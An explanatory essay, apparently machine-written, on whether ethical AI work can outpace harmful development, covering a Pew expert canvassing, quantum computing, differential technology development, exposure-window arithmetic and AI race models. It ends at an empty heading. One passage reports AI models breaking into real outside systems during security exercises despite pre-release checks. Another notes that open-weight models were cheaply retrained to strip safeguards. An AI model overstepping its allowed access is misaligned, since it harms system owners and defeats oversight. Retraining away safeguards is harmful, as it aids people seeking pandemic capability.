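# Can ethical AI efforts outpace harmful AI development, and which side would quantum computing help?

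## What the question is and where it came from

In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center surveyed technologists, scholars, business leaders and activists about artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers asked whether, by 2030, most of the AI systems that organizations use would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good". Of the 602 people who answered, 68% said no and 32% said yes. Pew published their answers and long written explanations in June 2021 in *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, by Lee Rainie, Janna Anderson and Emily Vogels.

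Many of those who said no blamed motives, writing that companies want profit, governments want control over their populations, and the United States and China want to beat each other. Many who said yes saw growing agreement on principles from medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and some expected markets and courts to drive out the worst systems.

The researchers also asked how likely quantum computing, which uses the physics of atoms and other very small things, was to help create ethical AI within ten years. The 551 people who answered split almost evenly: 17% thought it very likely, 32% somewhat likely, 27% somewhat unlikely and 24% very unlikely (Pew Research Center, *About this canvassing of experts*, 2021).

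Pew Research Center's chapter on quantum computing, *Could a quantum leap someday aid ethical AI?*, quotes a written reply from an anonymous professor of government at a leading university: "Ethical efforts will occur in parallel with efforts that are not." The professor thought it mattered little whether quantum computing would assist ethical AI, and changed the question to whether it would "significantly retard less-favorable developments."

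The researchers had asked about a state of affairs in 2030, but the professor answered by comparing the speeds of ethical and harmful AI development, which is a harder test. A new technology might help ethical work a great deal and still fail that test if it helped everyone else just as much. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained why the two kinds of work run side by side. "You can't pick a world without AI," Templeton wrote, because anyone who stops developing it leaves the job to rivals.

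### Why the 68% is an opinion and not a forecast record

The headline number comes from a canvassing that Pew Research Center calls nonscientific, and Pew warns that the results do not extend to anyone beyond the people who replied. The researchers emailed more than 10,000 invitations and encouraged recipients to pass the link on. They received 602 replies, fewer than one for every sixteen invitations. The respondents were self-selected, and 77% of those who gave a location lived in North America.

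A better sample would fix only part of this. For a later survey, in autumn 2024, Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so its sample at least came from a defined group. But even a careful survey of opinions is not a forecast record, which needs people to assign probabilities to events that somebody can later check. The 2020 question offered only a yes or a no, so a respondent who was 51% sure gave the same answer as one who was 99% sure. The researchers who asked it also set no rule for deciding in 2030 whether "most" AI systems follow principles of the right kind.

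The canvassing was the twelfth in a series that began in 2004, and the earlier rounds have the same difficulty. Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet* describes the first round, in which 66% of 1,286 experts agreed that at least one devastating attack would hit the networks or the power grid within ten years. Only 32% agreed that people would use the internet to filter out political views they dislike. Scoring the attack prediction requires deciding what "devastating" means. In the 2009–10 round, 81% expected the internet to have made people more intelligent by 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson revisited eight of the old predictions in *Predicting the Internet* (2020). They interviewed some of the original respondents and described what had happened since, but did not score the predictions. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued the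 hopeful side on intelligence, told them he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people put probabilities on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Some of the participants were specialists, and some were "superforecasters" with a history of unusually accurate predictions. AI improved faster than both groups expected. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

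The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel that revisits some of its questions over time. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

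In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-run dangers, so we can't use it to judge whose pessimism to trust. The 602 respondents have no record of forecasting accuracy, so their reasons are more useful than their percentages.

### What "ethical" and "harmful" mean

The professor's remark depends on distinguishing ethical efforts from unethical ones, and the respondents did not agree on how to do that. Kathleen Carley, a computational social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to build AI on incompatible ethical foundations, so that a system could be ethical by one framework and not by another. Sam Adams, a researcher at the nonprofit institute RTI International, asked, "Whose ethics? Who decides and then who agrees to comply?" The Stanford economist Marcel Fafchamps thought the usual framing was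 wrong because every AI system already embodies some ethical principle, and the only open question is which one. A self-driving car, for example, must at some point favor either its occupants or the other people on the road.

We can distinguish ethical from harmful AI work without a settled theory of ethics. People who disagree about fair lending or the just distribution of wealth mostly agree that it is bad to steal patients' records, defraud pensioners, shut down a hospital's computers or lose control of a powerful machine. "Ethical" efforts here are those that make AI systems less likely to cause such widely condemned harms, or that use AI to protect people from them. "Harmful" development makes such harms more likely, whether or not anyone intends them. It includes the work of a company that releases a dangerous system because it did not bother to test it.

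This narrow definition leaves out much of what troubled the 602 respondents, above all AI that sells people things they do not need. The social researcher danah boyd would reject the exercise, because she told the researchers that we misunderstand ethics when we sort things into ethical and unethical. Some cases also remain borderline, such as military AI. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, listed the companies' turn to military customers as an emerging harm, but a government that buys such systems will often call them protection.

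### AI models and alignment

An AI model's *capabilities* are what it can do, whether or not anybody wants it to. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build frontier models. They generally keep the models on computers they control, and customers send in requests and get back answers. This lets the companies look for abuse, add filters and close accounts.

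None of this holds for an *open-weight model*. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from this, but nobody can recall a copy, and the developer does not see what people do with it.

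*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist who took part in the canvassing, gave an example of a misaligned robot. You ask it for an umbrella because it looks like rain, and it takes one from a little old lady and brings it to you. It has achieved the goal you gave it but ignored everything else you would have wanted. Alignment is one part of *safety research*, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm and also includes testing models and monitoring them in use.

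### Three contests inside the word "outpace"

People who ask whether ethical AI efforts can outpace harmful ones may have any of three contests in mind. The first is between safety research and capabilities, where the question is whether researchers can learn to align and test AI systems before those systems become much more powerful. The second is between defenders and attackers, who often use the same AI tools. The third is between careful developers, who test their models and hold them back when the tests go badly, and careless ones. The ethical side can be ahead in one contest and behind in another.

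For the *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are the panel's judgments, not measurements. Still, the three companies the panel rated most careful are also leading developers of frontier models, which is encouraging. Yet safety research was behind even at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises, and conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company called it critical that alignment and security "mature faster than capabilities advance."

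Defenders can stop some misuse of AI even while developers become less careful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's security staff disrupted a series of operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other abuses. This success is hard to measure, since a company can report only the abuse it noticed, and it depended on Anthropic running the models itself. Meanwhile, by the time the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The gap between careful and careless developers can also narrow because the careful ones lower their standards.

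Safety research could succeed while defenders still lose. Suppose researchers solve alignment, which nobody has done, and a model does precisely what its user intends with no harmful side effects. If a fraudster asks it for a thousand convincing letters in a bank's name, alignment doesn't prevent the harm, because the user intends it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can train it to refuse and can close the fraudster's account. If the model is open-weight, the fraudster can retrain it until it complies, and the better alignment works, the better the letters will be. Adams worried about this kind of access in the canvassing, expecting that cloud services and freely shared code would leave the technology "all too easy for an unethical player to exploit." Adams nevertheless favored universal access, arguing that it at least arms both sides equally. Whether equal access produces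 a stalemate depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend.

### What a quantum computer is

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, which are physical systems, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, whose states can be weighted combinations of 0 and 1. The weights are called amplitudes, and describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 qubits.

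Reading out *n* qubits yields just *n* ordinary bits. Chance decides the result, and the probability of each possible result is the squared size of its amplitude. A quantum computer therefore can't simply try every possible answer at once and pick the best, as people often assume. A programmer must arrange the calculation so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up before reading the result. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems with a suitable mathematical structure. The best-known is factoring, finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number, and much of the encryption now in use relies on factoring being hard. For most everyday computing, a quantum computer offers no advantage. Existing qubits also make frequent errors, so it takes several unreliable qubits to make one reliable one.

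David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, complained to the researchers that people use "quantum computing" as shorthand for very fast computers, when these are "highly specialized devices that are good at very specific tasks such as factoring." Some of the more hopeful respondents seem to have had very fast computers in mind. Sean Mead, a strategist at the consultancy Interbrand, expected "an exponential increase in computing power" that would leave AI systems more room for ethical considerations. It is impossible to know how many of the 49% who thought quantum computing was likely to help were picturing a general speed-up, which is another reason not to rely on the figure.

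Quantum computers are specialized machines, so they will speed up some kinds of AI work more than others, depending on the problems involved. Factoring interests people who want to read others' encrypted messages. Charlie Kaufman, a security architect at Dell EMC, also expected quantum computers to solve problems in physics and chemistry, and most people who want those solved are not attackers.

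## How the order in which technologies arrive affects risk

The damage a technology does depends partly on what people have already invented and adopted. For example, a quantum computer that can break today's encryption will do much less harm if people have replaced that encryption before it arrives. Cryptographers are trying to replace it in time with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and which they expect to resist attacks by quantum ones.

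In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argues that the Americas would have escaped the great epidemics that European ships brought if vaccines had come before long sea voyages. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later. People in China were inoculating one another against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries earlier.

### Differential technology development

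In a 2002 paper on the ways humanity could go extinct, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least if people could make it without rare materials or big factories (discussed in Michael Nielsen's 2024 *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with self-replicating nanobots one breach could be fatal. People have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

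Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and paired it with the "technology completion conjecture", which is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technologically possible unless research effectively stops. If that is right, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology, so the useful question is what people can prepare in the meantime.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They recommend considering a whole portfolio of technologies and deciding which to delay and which to speed up. Their model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies are arriving in time to displace some fossil fuels. They present the approach as one consideration among several in governing innovation. It works only if people can foresee what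 a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the approach but keeps the core advice.

"Differential Technology Development: A Responsible Innovation Principle for Navigating Technology Risks" distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Permissive action links, the coded locks that began to appear on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make it harder to set off a weapon without authority. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one largely unchanged and limits the damage, as seat belts do in cars. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as the chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting ones do.

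Alignment is a safety technology in this sense because it changes the AI model, while a tool that finds and repairs security holes in other software is a defensive technology. It is hard to think of a substitute for a frontier model, because the wide range of abilities that customers want is also what makes the model dangerous.

A protective technology's effect on risk depends on when it comes into wide use, not when it is invented. Sandberg notes that the military resented the coded locks, took many years to adopt them properly, and may even have set the codes to a row of zeros.

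### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time between the arrival of a threat and the point at which a defense against it is in wide use. Suppose it lasts G years, and that while it is open harm strikes at random, at an average rate of r times a year. Divide the window into many short intervals, each lasting t years. The chance of getting through one interval unharmed is about 1 − rt, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself G/t times. As the intervals shrink, the result approaches e^(−rG), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one harmful event is therefore

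1 − e^(−rG)

If r = 0.1, or one event per decade on average, a five-year window gives a 39% chance of harm and a three-year window gives 26%. Speeding up the defense by two years shortens the window as much as delaying the threat by two years. Delaying both by two years leaves the window at five years and the chance at 39%, so the harm only comes later. By this calculation, a pause in AI development helps only if work on defenses continues during it.

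How much a shorter window reduces risk depends heavily on r, the average number of harmful events per year. If r is one, the chance of at least one event is 99% over a five-year window and 95% over a three-year window. Reducing it to 26% would take a window of under four months. This probability is the right measure when a single event would be a catastrophe. For fraud or computer break-ins, the expected number of events, rG, is a better measure, and it falls from five to three. These rates are illustrations, and nobody knows r for an engineered pandemic or for losing control of a powerful AI system.

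The formula also assumes that harm stops once the defense is in place, which is rarely true. Suppose the defense blocks only a fraction q of the harm, and that the threat goes on forever. Over the T years after the threat arrives, the chance of at least one event becomes 1 − e^(−r[G + (1 − q)(T − G)]). With r = 0.1 and T = 30, the results are:

| Share of harm the defense blocks | Five-year window | Three-year window |
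|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% |
| 50% | 83% | 81% |

Deploying a defense two years earlier lowers the risk by 13 percentage points if the defense is perfect, but by about two if it blocks half the harm. Even if it blocks 90%, the harm that gets through has added as much risk after 55 years as the original five-year delay did, and it adds more after that.

Fire is an old threat of this kind. Anyone can start a fire for free, and people have been improving their defenses for millennia, as Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on defenses against fire in 2014 and still lost $55 billion, or about five dollars of defense for every dollar of loss.

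Some defenses have much more room to improve than others. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *AI biosecurity* that people can harden computer code until it is nearly impregnable, but can't do the same for the human body because they don't understand it well enough and can't change it enough. He concludes that better vaccines and cleaner indoor air won't be enough against AI-designed pathogens, and that we also have to stop people from making such pathogens. His argument is a reason to worry less about the table's column and more about its row, and to keep r low while the row stays bad.

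### Faster research and slow defenses

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people can't leave all the resulting problems for later AI systems to solve. Even if AI speeds up everything equally, so that inventions arrive in the same order, the risk can still rise.

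Suppose scientists would invent a vaccine four years before anyone could make the corresponding pathogen, and that manufacturing and distributing the vaccine takes three years. The vaccine is then in wide use a year before the pathogen can be made, so there is no exposure window. If AI makes all research ten times faster but factories, regulators and clinics work at their old pace, the four-year head start shrinks to about five months, while manufacturing and distribution still take three years. This opens an exposure window of 2.6 years. At r = 0.1, the chance of harm rises from zero to 23%.

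Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that defending against new threats often takes a coordinated response from all of society, which can move only as fast as its institutions. Faster research helps when the defense hasn't been invented yet, but it does little to speed up stockpiling, training or changes to building codes. This is a good reason to direct the first wave of AI research toward protective technologies, and to begin the slow parts of deployment before the threat is in sight.

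### Can anyone change the order?

Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technologies, none of which worked perfectly. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because people could copy code across borders. An international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which came into force in 1998, did better, and countries accepted it before anyone had used such weapons in battle. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight.

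AI gives mixed results on these tests. Training a frontier model takes large data centers, which are hard to hide. But demand for AI is enormous, and copying an open-weight model is about as easy as copying encryption software. Holding AI back is therefore most realistic before a model is trained, and close to impossible once someone has published the weights.

Speeding up a protective technology is often easier than stopping a dangerous one. Suppose ten developers can each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, even though they all mean well. Sandberg, Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective technologies. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of recognizing a good project, there is a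 65% chance that at least one will fund it.

Money can also do a lot over time. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth. Sandberg warns against using the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program as models, because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget under the pressure of an arms race. Few defensive technologies will get that level of funding or urgency.

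### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

All of this assumes we know which technologies protect us. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that research on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish a book on it. American engineers translated the book and used it for the stealth bomber.

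Nielsen's examples are harder, because people still disagree about them after hearing all the facts. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks purely defensive, yet many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Even Bostrom's 2002 paper is an example. In it, he lists surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk and recommends developing superintelligence early because it would help us defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence makes things worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective.

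Sandberg thinks predictions about a technology's risks are unreliable but not hopeless. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from the technology's basic properties, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell from the energies involved that it would be far more destructive than chemical explosives. The quantum threat to encryption is similarly predictable because it follows directly from the ability to factor large numbers. But Sandberg warns that prediction works less well for general-purpose technologies, and AI is among the most general. We can't usefully classify all AI as protective or dangerous. We have a better chance with a specific application, such as a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens.

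In *Which Future?*, Nielsen objects that the knowledge behind such tools can be used for both protection and harm. Gene therapists want to learn how to build viruses that evade the immune system so they can deliver treatments, and the same skill would help someone design a pandemic. Vaccines are among the clearest protective technologies, yet Nielsen notes that denying a vaccine to some group can turn it into a weapon. Similarly, in Sandberg's smallpox example, a vaccine held by Europeans in 1492 would have helped the people of the Americas only if the Europeans had shared it.

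I think this limits the proposal but doesn't defeat it. A discovery that brings the threat and the defense forward by the same amount leaves the exposure window unchanged, and Bostrom already treated such discoveries as roughly neutral for security. The important choices come later, when people decide which applications to build and who gets them. A lab that understands immune evasion can work on broad vaccines or publish a recipe for a pathogen that evades immunity, and those have very different effects on the window. Nielsen recommends that diverse, independent evaluators keep reassessing whether a line of work is protective. That is sensible, though it gets harder as research speeds up.

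### What delay costs

Delaying a technology also delays any benefits it would bring. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes this case in *My techno-optimism* (2023) with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. Buterin had polled people on whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for delay, and he worried that many of them underestimated the harm of waiting a decade.

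Sandberg describes a version of this argument in which moving to a world with advanced AI is dangerous, but so is staying where we are, because we remain exposed to harms that safe AI might have helped us prevent.

The window formula gives a rough test of whether delay reduces total risk. Suppose the delayed technology would have ended another, equally bad danger that strikes at a rate of s a year. If the defense arrives on schedule, a two-year delay removes two years of exposure to the new threat, which subtracts 2r from the exponent, but adds two years of exposure to the old danger, which adds 2s. Delay therefore reduces total risk only when r is larger than s. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about which danger is greater, with one side thinking it is AI and the other thinking it is disease, war and poverty.

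Speeding up the defense by two years also subtracts 2r from the exponent and adds nothing to it. This costs money, but it doesn't require anyone to give up a cure. So it makes sense to speed up defenses wherever possible, and to delay only technologies where r is high and the defense can't arrive any sooner.

### Can alignment work make things worse?

Nielsen objects in his 2025 essay that much of what people call safety research makes the threat arrive sooner. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s to align AI systems. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the general public, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the current race between AI companies.

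Nielsen thinks that alignment hastens dangers and does little to contain them, because others can remove the alignment. A team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen compares aligning one AI system to making safe matches. We protect ourselves from fire by changing the world around the match, with building materials, alarms and fire services. Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but hopes to be "totally wrong".

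Part of the essay's reasoning counts against the charge that alignment researchers have done harm. Nielsen argues that companies will always pay for alignment because customers demand it, as Microsoft learned in 2016 when users taught its chatbot Tay to deny the Holocaust soon after its release. But if the market will supply alignment anyway, a researcher who refuses to do it will probably be replaced, and refusing won't slow anything down. The argument supports Nielsen's practical advice, which is to work on kinds of safety that nobody can sell, better than it supports the charge.

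Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen agrees that alignment is necessary, but considers it a subsidiary goal that will rarely be short of people to work on it.

I find it most useful to judge safety work by how it changes the window between the arrival of a threat and the arrival of a defense against it. Work that brings the threat forward by one year and the defense by two is still worth doing, but work that does the reverse is harmful even if it is called safety research. Which effect a given research program has is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to measure how much safety research overlaps with capability research.

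### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's 2023 essay responded to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" had called for faster technological progress in nearly every area. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. The areas to accelerate include protection against physical attack and disease, computer security, and defenses against false information.

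Buterin's d/acc adds to Bostrom's proposal a concern about who controls defensive technologies. Bostrom's 2002 paper made an exception for technologies that help attack and defense equally, counting them as an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" developed them. Buterin distrusts such exceptions and wants defenses that spread power instead of concentrating it. The careers organization 80,000 Hours reported that d/acc had inspired a program for new companies at Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator.

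By January 2025 Buterin had concluded that acceleration alone would not be enough. According to a summary by the crypto news site ChainCatcher (2025), he proposed in a follow-up essay that the users, deployers and developers of AI be legally liable for harm. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90–99%. His approach would then follow both halves of Bostrom's formula, slowing dangerous technology as well as speeding up protective technology.

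Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the idea that people at reckless AI companies should quit and warn the public. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the AI companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as they can, pause when their models are about to become really dangerous, work on safety, and release a model just before less careful rivals catch up. In effect, they would try to fit the whole exposure window inside their lead, so that the defense is ready when the threat becomes widespread.

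Buterin objects that every side in a race can believe it is the good one. Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks plan C is the second kind. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also argues that if several labs tried the plan, each could see the others as a danger, and an arms race would result. He would rather combine public access to models with widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

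Public access gives attackers a model on the same day as defenders, so this plan depends on defenders putting it to use faster. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports Buterin's reason to expect that they can in software, which is that if AI can prove hard mathematical theorems, it can also prove that a program is secure. He acknowledges that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave something important out. I find the argument fairly convincing for software, where a proof can protect every copy of a program at once. It doesn't carry over to disease, because a proof can't make people immune and each person still has to be vaccinated.

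## Why competing developers may cut back on safety

Under Plan C, a careful company would stop while its rivals keep going. The heads of several leading AI companies have warned publicly of catastrophe, but they might still be reluctant to stop. Researchers have built mathematical models of why, and one of the earliest is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A race in which caution costs speed

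In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

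Once one developer wins the race, only its precautions matter. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

The maximum skill level, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting back on safety rarely changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled and the least careful one wins.

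A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI first, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

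### Two teams

In a race between two teams, with µ and e set to 1, suppose that neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting to 0.79. The cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8, because the AI avoids disaster 80% of the time, so the extra chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut.

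The other team makes the same calculation and also cuts safety. Both teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a team would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005 from the next cut. At that level, the race ends in disaster half the time.

Each team now has a 25% chance of winning with a working AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed at complete safety. But a team that went back to complete safety alone would have only a 12.5% chance.

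If enmity falls to 0.5, a team values a rival's success half as much as its own. Overtaking the rival is then worth half as much as before, so even a team at complete safety gains nothing by cutting back. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero, with no change in the teams' skill or the technology.

### More teams and more information

With five teams at the original enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A small cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning as it did with fewer teams. But each team now wins only one time in five, and its own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. In general, when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, they settle at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

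Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
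| Five teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all teams know each other's skill, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up can't gain by choosing a lower one. In the model, at an enmity of 1, the highest safety level that meets this condition equals the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

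Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five if each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The result about information depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assume instead that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. When small leads don't settle the race, the first effect is usually larger, so openness usually makes the race safer. Their model also allows the losers' AI systems to do harm, which raises the risk because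 the losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners.

### What each added firm does

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

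Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects it to leave the firm worse off. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result under the name "suicide region". This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to build it.

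Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes the race safer because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes the race riskier. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase risk in a market with only a few developers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that bound all three and served their joint interest would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

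Each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds, but this explains little of the labs' speed. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the rG in the exposure-window formula. A lab that cared only about earning its money sooner and about its own third of the danger would accept another month's delay whenever that cut cumulative hazard by more than 0.0075. At racing speed, another month would cut it by 0.083, eleven times as much. The labs still don't wait, because each wants the prize for arriving first.

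The calculation partly assumes its conclusion. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the pull of the prize so that labs would choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the pull must be if labs race that fast, but it is not evidence that they do. If the whole transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of pull would lead labs in the model to put half their computing power into research.

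Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

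### Rivals that hold each other back

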